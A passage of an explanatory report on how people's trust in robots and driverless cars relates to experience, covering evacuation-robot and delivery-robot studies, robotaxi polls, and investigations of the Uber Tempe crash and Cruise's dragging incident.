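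The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016) quotes the researchers as saying that only errors during the emergency itself stopped anyone from following the robot. People took some account of what the robot was doing at the time, but almost none of what it had done a few minutes earlier. In the laboratory studies of diagnostic aids, by contrast, an early failure made people check more carefully.

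### Doubts about the danger, and contrary results

The researchers themselves suggested several other explanations. Participants may have realised that the fire wasn't real, followed the robot out of politeness, or assumed they had to follow it to complete the experiment. The last explanation is a serious possibility because they had agreed on arrival to follow the robot. If they felt perfectly safe, they had nothing to lose by following it, and their behaviour is weak evidence of how much people trust a robot when they are at risk.

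Participants also had a sensible reason to prefer the back exit, since the smoke was in the hallway they had come through. The dark room result weakens this objection, because avoiding smoke is no reason to head for a blocked room. It doesn't rule out obedience, since someone who wants to please an experimenter might go there too.

Wagner, one of the researchers, later wrote in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that laboratory results can't be assumed to show how people react in a real emergency, because people fleeing a threat may be confused and tense, and may react to a robot without considering its performance. Real fear could therefore make people more obedient than the students were, or make them ignore the robot.

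Members of the same group got nearly the opposite result online. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), paid internet workers had to find their way out of two virtual mazes. They were either offered a bonus for speed or warned that they would not survive if they took too long. Before each maze, they chose whether to use a guide robot. A good robot could reach the exit within 30 seconds. One bad robot took 90 seconds, and another went to a corner with no exit and stopped. Self-reported trust fell by 53% after poor guidance, and people who reported less trust were much less likely to choose the robot (a correlation of 0.745).

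In pilot studies for this experiment, Robinette and colleagues had to discard several kinds of failure because participants didn't recognise them. Some people spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that searched everywhere except the place where the exit was. Others watched a robot repeatedly drive into a wall without realising that anything had gone wrong. The 53% drop therefore reflects how people respond to failures that the researchers chose because they were easy to see.

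The difference between the two experiments has several possible causes. Participants in the maze made a deliberate choice about the same task the robot had just failed at. Those in the building had seen it fail at a different task, finding a meeting room, and then had to decide amid smoke and a blaring alarm. Georgia Tech's researchers suspect that the robot became an "authority figure" under pressure. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from Wagner's group, describes the effects of people's prior attitudes, the type of emergency and the robot's human-likeness as still a matter of speculation.

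Other evacuation studies found far less obedience. Wagner describes a test by another team in which a physical robot persuaded only about 12% of evacuees to follow it. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) mentions simulations in which people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. So the unanimous 2016 result shows that people can disregard a robot's recent failures in one setting, but it is a poor estimate of how many would do so in a real fire.

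### A robot at the dormitory door

Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, studied people with no experience of the robot they met, unlike the students in the evacuation experiment, who had seen their robot at work before relying on it. The researchers stationed a small wheeled robot at the locked entrances of two Harvard student residences on evenings in March 2016. A hidden operator drove the robot, which said to people as they approached, "Hello! Would you let me in?"

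The residents had reasons for caution. Signs at the doors told them not to let strangers in behind them, and within the previous week students had received an email about thieves who got in that way. The university had also received several bomb threats over four years. In some trials the robot waited inside and asked to be let out. In others, the researchers disguised it as a delivery robot from an invented company, Robot Grub, and had it carry a box of cookies.

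| Robot's request | People on their own who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| To enter, undisguised | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| To enter, as a delivery robot | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Disguising the robot as a delivery robot made people who were alone four times as likely to let it in, although the machine and its operator were the same. Their general attitudes can't explain the difference, because both groups later reported similar trust in autonomous systems. On a scale from 1 to 5, individuals who met the plain robot averaged 3.10 and those who met the delivery robot averaged 3.06.

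The cookies may have worked mainly by giving people a reason to help the robot, rather than by overcoming a healthy suspicion that had kept the rate at 19%. Many participants said they didn't know what the plain robot was for, and some saw no harm in leaving it alone. If people had been worried about security, they should have been much more willing to let the robot out than in. That difference wasn't statistically significant, though the groups were small.

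In 15 of the 72 trials, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those 15 they helped it anyway. Booth and colleagues consider this one of their most notable results, but the interview may partly explain it. They asked people who had helped what concerns they'd had, but asked people who had refused why they did so. Someone who refused because the robot seemed pointless might not have mentioned a bomb even if they had thought of one.

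The experiment also didn't compare the robot with a human stranger. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts around 1999. People hold doors for each other too, so the residents' behaviour may reflect ordinary courtesy more than any special trust in robots. At least one person let the robot in so that she could share the video on Snapchat.

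### Near-conflicts and comfort on an Arizona campus

Delivery robots that people meet every day are a better test of the effects of familiarity. Starship Technologies' six-wheeled robots, which travel at about four miles per hour, have carried food around Northern Arizona University since March 2019. In *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022) filmed the robots among people and asked people how comfortable they felt, so readers can compare perceived safety with observed safety.

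Gehrke and colleagues filmed ten places on campus over five days and looked for moments when a robot and a person crossed the same spot within five seconds of each other. The gap between one leaving the spot and the other arriving is called post-encroachment time. They classed a gap of up to 1.5 seconds as dangerous and one of up to three seconds as moderate. They excluded encounters that people had started on purpose.

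Of 192 close encounters with pedestrians or cyclists, 66 were moderate and 40 were dangerous. In 12 of the dangerous encounters, the gap was zero, meaning either a collision or a person's body passing directly over the robot.

These labels probably exaggerate the danger. Gehrke and colleagues call their thresholds "somewhat subjective and arbitrary". A robot at four miles per hour covers less than three metres in 1.5 seconds, and two people crossing a busy courtyard often pass that close. The 192 encounters also exclude those with gaps over five seconds, so the figures don't mean that a fifth of all meetings with a robot were dangerous.

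When the robot reached the crossing point first, half of the pedestrians in dangerous encounters did nothing to avoid it, compared with about a third of those in encounters with the widest gaps. This difference may reflect complacency, with pedestrians relying on the robot to avoid them. It may also arise because swerving widens the gap, so encounters in which the pedestrian didn't swerve were more likely to count as dangerous. Some pedestrians may also have seen that the robot was already turning away.

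The survey took place in April 2022, three years after the robots arrived. Of 522 people, nearly all of them young adults, 61% were comfortable or very comfortable sharing paths with the robots as pedestrians, and 12% were uncomfortable. Among those who answered as cyclists, only 28% were comfortable. Yet 38 of the 40 dangerous encounters on video involved pedestrians. Close encounters with pedestrians were also more often dangerous (22%) than those with cyclists (9%), though there were only 23 with cyclists.

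The pedestrians were more comfortable around the robots than the cyclists were, but had closer calls. Their comfort may still be reasonable, because it could reflect how bad a collision would be as well as how likely it is. A cyclist who hits a robot may be thrown to the ground, while a pedestrian may only bruise a shin.

People's own encounters with the robots affected their answers. Seventy-one percent said they had changed their path because of one. Of these, 57% were comfortable as pedestrians, compared with 73% of those who had never had to move. Gehrke and colleagues also showed everyone a video of a pedestrian dodging a robot about a second before they would have collided. With other answers held constant, people who had changed their own path had about 40% lower odds of giving the scene a more comfortable rating.

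Customers who ordered from the robots at least two or three times a month had about 38% higher odds of giving a more comfortable rating. If ordering caused the comfort, their trust lacked functional specificity, because a meal that arrives warm is evidence about the delivery service but almost no evidence about how the robot behaves on a crowded path. Comfort could also have led to more orders, since people who dislike the robots presumably order from them less.

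Nearly half of the enrolled students were in their first year, so not everyone had three years' experience with the robots. The final statistical models also don't account for how long each person had lived with them. The survey describes people in a place where robots were familiar, but it can't show whether their comfort grew with time.

### Pavement pilots in Pittsburgh and San José

City residents met delivery robots under more selective conditions. In *Sharing the Sidewalk*, Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023) observed a six-month pilot of Kiwibot's delivery robots in Pittsburgh in 2021. Residents placed only nine orders, so Kiwibot ran another 1,400 simulated deliveries with no cargo. No more than three robots worked at a time, mostly on wide or quiet pavements, and the company kept them indoors in heavy rain and snow. Much of one neighbourhood was too difficult for them because its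 pavements were cracked, blocked or missing.

A resident could hardly learn from this how the robots would cope on a narrow pavement in January. Weinberg and colleagues saw people who knew little about the robots make up stories about what they were for. They also saw robots distract children and dogs, get in people's way and get stuck, and saw passers-by help the robots.

In San José, California, students watched Kiwibot's robots for 12 hours and questioned 82 pedestrians. *Robots Among Us* (Alexander, 2022) reports that more than 80% of the pedestrians felt safe or very safe around the robots. Many of them had never seen a delivery robot in person, so their confidence can't have come from experience.

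The observers recorded close calls but no collisions. This is only limited evidence that the robots were safe, because people did most of the avoiding. The robots stopped and started seemingly at random, and pedestrians walked round them or changed direction much more often than robots moved round people. A worse robot might also have had no collisions as long as pedestrians kept stepping aside. Weinberg and colleagues describe a study in the Netherlands in which researchers deliberately drove a robot as if it ignored everyone, and people had to move out of its way.

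### Appearance, apologies and novelty

The cookies at Harvard changed how people treated a robot without changing how it worked, and other features of a robot can do the same. Booth and colleagues note that several participants in the evacuation experiment said they followed the robot because of its illuminated sign. In Lee and See's terms, they learned the robot's purpose from the sign and gave that more weight than its performance. *The Development of Overtrust* (2021) warns that a human-like shape can also suggest more ability than a robot has. In an experiment by Waytz and colleagues, which Booth and colleagues cite, people expected a driverless car to be more competent the more human-like features it had.

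Apologies can also restore trust without making a robot's next error less likely. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024), 62% of participants said that errors had damaged their view of a robot's reliability, yet 84% still regarded robots as reliable after dealing with them. When a robot apologised, 87% found the apology effective in restoring trust. An apology is some evidence that the robot can detect its own errors, but a designer can add one to any robot.

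A robot's speed is visible and matters for safety, because a faster robot leaves people less time to react and hits harder. In *No Need for Speed?*, Song, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025) drove a delivery robot at seven speeds towards people standing in a corridor. Average safety ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell as they should, from 6.3 at one mile per hour to 2.6 at seven. In the larger version of the study, which used videos, ratings did not differ significantly between people who said they were familiar with robots and those who did not.

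Novelty may explain much of what researchers observe in the field. The most common reaction in San José was to take a photograph, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge that some residents may have let the researchers' robot in because the situation was unusual. None of these studies followed the same people from their first encounter with a robot until encounters became routine. People in Arizona sounded less enthusiastic than those in San José, but the two surveys asked different questions of different populations, so the difference doesn't show that trust fades once the novelty is gone.

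### What people can learn from robots but not from cars

Misplaced trust in a delivery robot usually does little harm. Kiwibot's machine weighs about 15 kilograms, and at its top speed of 6.4 kilometres per hour it has about as much energy as a 2.5-kilogram bag dropped from one metre. A two-tonne car at 50 kilometres per hour has nearly 8,000 times as much. Pedestrians who barely glance at a delivery robot may therefore be giving it as much attention as the stakes warrant. The stakes are higher for some people, however. The main worry San José residents raised in interviews was that robots might block parts of the pavement that disabled people need.

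Small robots also fail often and visibly. Those in San José got stuck nine times and tipped over three times in nine hours of observation, and bystanders set them right every time. Nine events are enough to estimate that a robot gets stuck between once every two hours and twice an hour. One person could learn this rate in a day or two, whereas a robotaxi passenger would need centuries of riding to learn the rate of injury crashes.

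People can therefore learn a lot about robots' common faults from experience, and they seem to do so, since they stop to help. They learn much less about whether a robot will trip someone who can't see it or roll in front of a fast cyclist. Alexander counted fast-moving cars and cyclists that failed to see the robot among the most worrying incidents, and a pedestrian learns nothing about those by freeing a stuck robot from a kerb.

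## Surveys of people with and without experience of driverless cars

Opinion polls reach far more people than experiments do, and some compare people who have ridden in a driverless car with people who haven't. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how comfortable they would be riding in one. 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, while 71% said not too or not at all comfortable. Among the 5% who had ridden in one, 40% said extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not.

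Only about 250 respondents had ridden in a driverless car, so the margin of error on the 40% is at least six points either way. That is far too small to explain a 35-point gap. Riders are more comfortable, but the poll can't show whether riding made them so.

### Who chooses to ride

People who already like the idea of a driverless car are more likely to ride in one. The table applies Pew's percentages to a hypothetical group of 1,000 adults, where "comfortable" means extremely or very comfortable.

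| | Have ridden | Have not ridden | Share who have ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 20 | 48 | 29% |
| Not comfortable | 30 | 902 | 3% |

The whole gap Pew found would appear without riding changing anyone's mind if comfortable people were about nine times as likely as others to take a ride.

If people who were already comfortable with driverless cars were only three times as likely as others to ride in one, about 15% of riders would have been comfortable beforehand, and riding would have to explain the rise from 15% to 40%. If they were more than nine times as likely, riding must have made some people less comfortable. Pew's figures are consistent with all of these possibilities.

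A ninefold difference is plausible, since equally large differences exist between age groups. In *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026 and found that 12.8% of those aged 25 to 44 had ridden in a driverless car, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. The figures were 18.1% for people with graduate degrees and 3.1% for those with some college education or an associate degree.

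Education can't explain Pew's gap by itself, however. Batur and Pendyala found that people with graduate degrees were roughly three times as likely to be comfortable as people who had not gone beyond high school. Even if every rider had a graduate degree and every non-rider had stopped at high school, education would make riders only about three times as likely to be comfortable, not eight times as Pew found. The comparison is rough because Batur and Pendyala also counted people who were "somewhat" comfortable. But it suggests that adjusting for education would still leave a gap, which could come from riding or from the attitudes that led people to ride.

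Riders also have different travel habits from non-riders. YipitData (2026), a company that analyses electronic receipts, found that Waymo users took an average of 22.8 ride-hailing trips in the first half of 2025, compared with 12.9 for Uber customers in the same cities who never used Waymo.

Some people may also have said they had ridden in a driverless car when they hadn't. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, the USC Schaeffer Institute (2026) found that 5% of residents had used a driverless taxi in the past year. Pew found the same share for the whole country, though most of it has no such service. This could be because Pew asked about any ride ever, including rides on holiday, but some respondents may have counted a trip in a partly automated car. If one in five of the people who told Pew they had ridden was mistaken, and they were as likely to be comfortable as other non-riders,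 then about 49% of the real riders were comfortable, and the gap between riders and non-riders is larger than the published one.

### Riders who already trusted the cars

The market-research company J.D. Power has asked riders whether their trust changed. It has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells its *U.S. Robotaxi Experience Study* to robotaxi operators and carmakers as a way to "Build Trust, Accelerate Adoption". In the 2024 edition, 76% of riders were confident about riding in a fully automated car, compared with 34% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20% of the general population without experience of riding in one. J.D. Power (2024) said that once people ride in a robotaxi, "they like it". *Self-Driving Taxis Gain Trust Among Users* (Hope, 2024) reports that the sample was 773 people in five robotaxi cities and 3,000 elsewhere.

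The company's 2023 study suggests that much of this confidence predated the ride. J.D. Power surveyed 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco and described the riders as "new-tech adopters". Autobody News' *Most People Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community* reports that 51% of riders already had high trust and kept it, 47% gained trust and 2% lost it.

If about half of riders trusted the cars before they rode, compared with 20% of the public, roughly 31 points of the 56-point gap in trust between riders and the public in 2024 existed before the riders' first ride. This estimate is rough because the two studies asked different questions and a pleasant ride may have changed how people remembered their earlier opinion. The 47% who gained trust are some evidence that riding itself affects trust, as the before-and-after studies in Guangzhou found.

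### Opinion as robotaxis spread

Matthew Conde of AAA Idaho expects some of the public's fear of driverless cars to subside quickly as people gain personal experience with them. He gives the example of a ride he took in Arizona, but he had also learned how the car's sensors work, which most passengers never do.

National opinion hasn't followed this prediction so far. The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that comfort with robotaxis declined over those six years. The survey asked about Level 5 robotaxis, which could drive anywhere. Nobody has ridden in one, so even regular Waymo passengers were rating a hypothetical car. Over the same period, drivers came to prefer Level 2 systems, trust them more and see them as safer. Drivers have to supervise Level 2 systems, and misplaced trust is most dangerous in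 this kind of automation.

J.D. Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports that awareness of driverless cars is still growing but confidence is not. YouGov's polls are more favourable. The share of Americans enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars rose from 25% in *Driverless Cars* (2025) to 32% in *Driverless Cars* (2026), a change too large for sampling error alone to explain.

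YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during the year while more of them would consider using it, which is another reason not to infer trust from reliance. Expansion to more cities could explain the result, since people who think a little less of a company may still use it once it is available.

Living among driverless cars doesn't seem to have convinced people in Los Angeles that the cars are safe. In USC's survey of 1,280 residents, only 9% rated driverless vehicles safe or very safe from accidents, the lowest share for any form of transport. The share was 12% for ride-hailing cars with a driver, which was not significantly different, and 27% for private vehicles.

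British polls show little change in attitudes to driverless cars, but they can't test the effect of familiarity because few Britons have had a chance to ride in one. In January, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults whether they would ride in a driverless car "if they were allowed on British roads", and 68% were unwilling. In November, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy. An older YouGov poll had also found 73% uncomfortable, though its wording may have differed.

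In YouGov's May 2026 poll of 1,112 Americans, 71% wanted more regulation of driverless cars and 6% wanted less. Only about 45 of them had ridden in one, too few to show whether riders feel less need for regulation. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, found that people in Texas supported self-driving vehicles but also wanted stronger safety standards.

### Opinion after well-known crashes

Many people learn about driverless cars mainly from news reports, which are often about crashes. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking with a bicycle. AAA asked American drivers whether they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car a few months before the crash and again soon after it.

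| When AAA asked | Drivers afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | about 75% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018, after the crash | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

The first figure comes from *American drivers conflicted about self-driving cars* (Augusta Free Press). By January 2018, fear was falling, and AAA estimated that 20 million more drivers would trust a self-driving car than a year earlier (Korosec, 2018, *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars*). Fear then jumped to 73%, which Hawkins links to several publicised crashes, two of them fatal, in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*. A year later, only 19% of people in AAA's survey would have been comfortable putting family members in a fully self-driving car (Insurance Journal, 2019).

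The 13-point rise between 2022 and 2023 is harder to link to one event. CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* mentions investigations of fatal crashes and the controversy over Tesla's Autopilot. If these caused the rise, people were judging driverless cars partly by cars that need a driver. By January 2025, the share of people who were afraid had fallen back to 61%, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). But only 13% of drivers said they would trust such a car, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*.

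One death can be strong evidence about a small fleet, so the 2018 rise wasn't necessarily an overreaction. Test fleets at the time had driven only a few million miles each. Cars with the same death rate as human drivers would have about a 3% chance of killing anyone in three million miles, so Herzberg's death was a good reason to think worse of Uber's cars, but a much weaker reason to think worse of other companies' cars. AAA asked about self-driving cars in general, so we can't tell from its survey whether people made that distinction.

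BikePGH, a group that represents cyclists and pedestrians in Pittsburgh, where Uber had also been testing, ran a survey in 2017 and repeated it after the crash. In its *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019), 37% of respondents said Herzberg's death had made their opinion of sharing the road with the cars more negative, and about 60% reported no change. Many of the written comments blamed Uber and its handling of the death rather than the technology as a whole, which is the kind of distinction that calibrated trust requires.

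Over two years, the share of the survey's respondents who had cycled near one of the cars rose from 35% to 53%, and the share who had met one on foot rose from 46% to 61%. Over the same period, respondents came to feel slightly safer around the cars, and they continued to feel safer around them than around human drivers.

Some of this change may have been a response to better driving. In 2017, several cyclists complained that the cars passed closer than the four feet state law requires, but in 2019 such complaints were rare. Cyclists can see how much room a car gives them, so they can learn this from experience. On one street, they also noticed that cars run by another company, Argo AI, didn't leave them enough room to cross diagonal railway tracks at a right angle.

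But people got little warning of a more serious failure from the encounters. A year before one of Uber's cars killed Herzberg, respondents to the first survey felt slightly safer around driverless test cars than around human drivers.

The comparison between the two years has other weaknesses. Uber stopped testing on the streets after the crash, so most later encounters involved Argo's cars, and people may have felt safer because the fleet was different. The respondents, 1,119 in 2017 and 795 in 2019, volunteered through BikePGH's website, its email list and news articles, and nearly half of those in 2019 said they were BikePGH members. The two surveys didn't follow the same people, so differences in who chose to answer could also explain a slight change.

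### Separating the effect of riding from the choice to ride

The figures Pew and USC have published so far compare different people at one point in time, so they don't show whether riders were already comfortable before their first ride. Because both recruit respondents from standing panels, they could find out by questioning the same non-riders again a year later and comparing those who had since taken a ride with those who had not.

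The AAA Foundation also surveyed some households in more than one year, but the researchers used only one randomly chosen response from each. This kept the responses independent, which was reasonable for estimating national trends, but it meant the analysis could not show how individual households changed.

Even a panel can't fully separate the effect of a ride from changes that would have happened anyway. A person who takes a first ride in June may have been growing more comfortable since January, and would have continued to without the ride. Researchers could address this by offering free rides to a randomly chosen half of a large group and later comparing everyone who was offered a ride, including those who declined, with everyone who wasn't.

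Suppose the offer persuades 30% of people to ride who otherwise wouldn't have, and the share of people who are comfortable is 6 percentage points higher in the half that received it. If the offer changes opinions only by getting people to ride, the whole difference comes from that 30%. Riding therefore raises the share of them who are comfortable by 6/0.30, or 20 percentage points.

Researchers could study people who see the cars without riding in them by comparing how opinion changes in a city from before robotaxis arrive to after with how it changes over the same period in a similar city that has none. J.D. Power found that confidence was 34% among non-riders in robotaxi cities and 20% nationally. This comparison is weaker evidence, because people in San Francisco may have been more confident than the average American before robotaxis arrived.

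### Comfort and estimated crash risk

Almost all of these polls measure comfort, fear, trust or willingness to ride rather than people's estimates of how often the cars crash, so the answers can't be compared with a crash record.

Comfort with driverless cars depends on more than the risk of crashes. In Los Angeles, 21% of women felt safe from harassment or crime in driverless taxis, compared with 13% in ride-hailing cars with a driver. Batur and Pendyala found that 24.7% of Americans would be comfortable riding alone in a driverless car but only 16.1% sharing one with strangers, although the car would drive the same way. Jervis (2026) reports in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* that Britons' greatest fear about the cars is job losses. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners feel uncomfortable with the cars, yet they tend to believe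 that the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

People without experience of driverless cars can also make sensible distinctions about when to trust them. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 British adults, 22% said they would be comfortable with driverless taxis only in good weather. In J.D. Power's 2026 survey, 54% of Americans had high trust in self-driving vehicles for tasks such as picking up food, but only 31% did for transporting children. Riders who make similar distinctions may therefore not have learned to do so by riding.

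YouGov's May 2026 poll came closest to asking about risk. When asked which is currently safer to ride in, 65% of respondents chose a car driven by an average person and 7% chose a driverless car. Waymo's crash record suggests that the majority is wrong about Waymo's cars, but the question didn't name a company, so people may have been thinking of a fleet with a worse record. The answers also don't show whether people think driverless cars are slightly more dangerous or a hundred times more dangerous. YouGov had too few riders in its sample to compare their answers with everyone else's, whereas Pew had about 250.

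In the same poll, 61% said they would feel unsafe as a passenger in a driverless car, but only 34% thought widespread use of such cars would increase deaths and injuries. At least 27% therefore said they would feel unsafe without expecting more people to be hurt.

Answers to questions about crossing the road are similarly mixed. About a quarter of the people in Batur and Pendyala's survey said they would cross more readily in front of a driverless car because they trust it to stop. But only 11% of people in YouGov's poll thought a driverless car was safer to meet at a crosswalk than one driven by an average person. The wording may explain part of the difference, since people often agree with statements they are shown. If some people do cross more readily in front of a car they don't consider safer, asking how comfortable they feel would not reveal the danger.

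To measure calibration, a pollster could ask: "Out of a million five-mile trips in Waymo's driverless cars in this city, how many would involve a crash that injured someone? How many would there be if ordinary drivers made the same trips?" According to Waymo's figures, the answers are about 3 and 19. Few people can judge risks this small, so the ratio between the two answers matters more than either number. Someone who answered 300 and 1,900 would overestimate both numbers about a hundredfold but still get the ratio right.

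The pollster would have to ask the question of riders and non-riders of at least two fleets with different records. If the true figures for two fleets were 3 and 30, and riders of both said about 5, they would have learned nothing about the difference from riding. The answers would be hard to check in the United States, because the other major operators don't publish their mileage.

It would also need questions about behaviour, such as how often people step out in front of the cars, because people can overestimate a risk and still take it, as Barron and Ursino's students did.

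## What accident and safety investigations show

Accident investigators have the car's data, video from inside it and access to the people involved, so they can often explain how a particular failure happened, which polls and experiments seldom do. A good investigation can establish that a mechanism exists, for example that a trained person can stop watching an automated car and that someone can die as a result.

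One case can't establish how often supervisors stop watching. Investigators arrive after something has gone wrong, so they rarely examine people who stopped watching and didn't crash. If an inattentive supervisor's car kills a pedestrian, the crash doesn't show whether nearly all of her colleagues were equally inattentive or none of them were.

Cases can also show who noticed a fault first. Everyday contact with the machines gives the public some protection if passengers and bystanders tend to notice faults, but much less if only someone with the company's data can.

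### The Tempe crash

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 had an operator in the driver's seat to monitor the car. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The operator had completed a three-week training course and had travelled the 11.2-mile test route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber's fleet had covered the route about 50,000 times.

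That night, the operator put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before she left the garage, and it streamed a television show for the whole trip. She looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for the car to travel a third of a mile at the speed limit. That look did not lead to a collision, although it came just one lap before the fatal crash, on the same stretch of road where Herzberg died.

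| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approaches at about 45 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, with Herzberg in the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision but holds back from braking | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holds back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow | Looking at the road |
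| 0.02 | Still travelling at about 39 mph | Begins to steer |

Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross the road away from a crosswalk. The software kept reclassifying Herzberg and disregarded her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted her path. Uber had also programmed it to delay hard braking for a second in case of a false alarm, and relied on the operator to step in. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

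Uber's records list no earlier collision with a pedestrian, but they could not have shown that the car was safe. By the rule of three, 73 laps without hitting anyone can't rule out a collision rate as high as one every 24 laps, and even the fleet's 50,000 laps can't rule out one every 17,000. These limits also apply only to a supervised car, because attentive operators may have braked on earlier laps for pedestrians the car would otherwise have hit.

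The NTSB called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". She was certainly watching less than the stakes warranted, but 73 uneventful laps may not have been the cause. She set up a television show before her shift, and she might have been doing that since her first week alone in the car. Video of her early laps could help settle the question, but investigators found no evidence that Uber had looked at any video of her before the crash.

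The operator's managers at Uber also relied on an absence of visible trouble. Uber had originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. It had cameras facing the operators but usually checked the video only after someone reported a possible violation, and the change had removed the colleague most likely to report one. Over about ten months, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Nobody had reported the operator in the Tempe crash, and Uber gave her a performance reward for the quarter in which she began working alone.

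The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak supervision of operators and its lack of measures against complacency. Insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department also contributed, since the state didn't review the safety of such tests before they began.

An alert operator could have saved Herzberg, and so could Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off while its test system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly, and found that its system would have avoided a collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

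### Google's trial with its own employees

Google also filmed people supervising its test cars, but it acted on what it saw before anyone was hurt. In autumn 2012 it lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees outside the project for the freeway part of their commute. According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), the volunteers signed forms promising to pay attention at all times and knew they were on camera. Within weeks, one turned round at 65 miles per hour to search the back seat for a laptop.

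Some test users of Google's autopilot driving feature napped, put on makeup or used their phones, as Dave (2017) reports in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*. A couple of days after the napping incident, Google abandoned designs that hand control back to a person. Its self-driving project later became Waymo.

The trial shows that people may stop watching even when they have promised to watch and are on camera. It also suggests that initial scepticism may not last. *How Google Tests Self-Driving Cars* (Vanian, 2016) reports that one volunteer, a Porsche owner, called the project "stupid" but later didn't want to give the car back.

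Neither Waymo nor Dave says how many volunteers stopped paying attention, so the trial doesn't show how common this was. Waymo also had a reason to publicise the story, because other companies were selling cars that needed supervision. But Waymo had seen such a car as a quick way to enter the market, and a company is unlikely to give that up over a trivial problem.

Part of the difficulty is that people need time to regain control. Waymo cites one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to do this safely, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds. Uber's software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so even an immediate alarm might have come too late for a distracted operator.

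### What Cruise told regulators

A driverless car has no supervisor who can become complacent, but it also has no driver to report what it did. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi also hit her. It then tried to pull over, which was meant to make the scene safer, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

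The software had lost track of the pedestrian and did not detect her under the car, although her legs were partly visible to a camera. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Philip Koopman argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by having the car wait for a remote assistant's confirmation before moving again.

According to Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Cruise's contract remote assistants seem to have known almost at once that the robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian, but the company's crisis team had to work this out for itself early the next morning.

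Cruise staff did not mention the dragging when they briefed NHTSA by video that morning, according to the US Department of Justice. They tried to show a recording of the crash, but the part with the dragging didn't play. Cruise gave the agency a copy of the recording the same day, but its written report left out the dragging, and so did a second report ten days after the crash. Cruise later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal penalty.

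California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. According to Luu's digest of an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the DMV said Cruise had shown it only part of the video and had not disclosed that the car moved forward after the first impact.

Cruise had hired the firm to review its response to the crash. After interviewing 88 employees and contractors, the firm found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators at the first briefings, according to Cruise's summary. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, so this finding deserves some caution. The firm still criticized Cruise, finding that even in meetings where the full video played, staff never said aloud that the car was dragging the woman. Two people familiar with the video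 said the dragging was easy to miss, according to Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024).

Within a day, NHTSA had footage of the dragging that no passenger would have had. But regulators can miss what a recording shows if the company's account of the crash leaves it out.

### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

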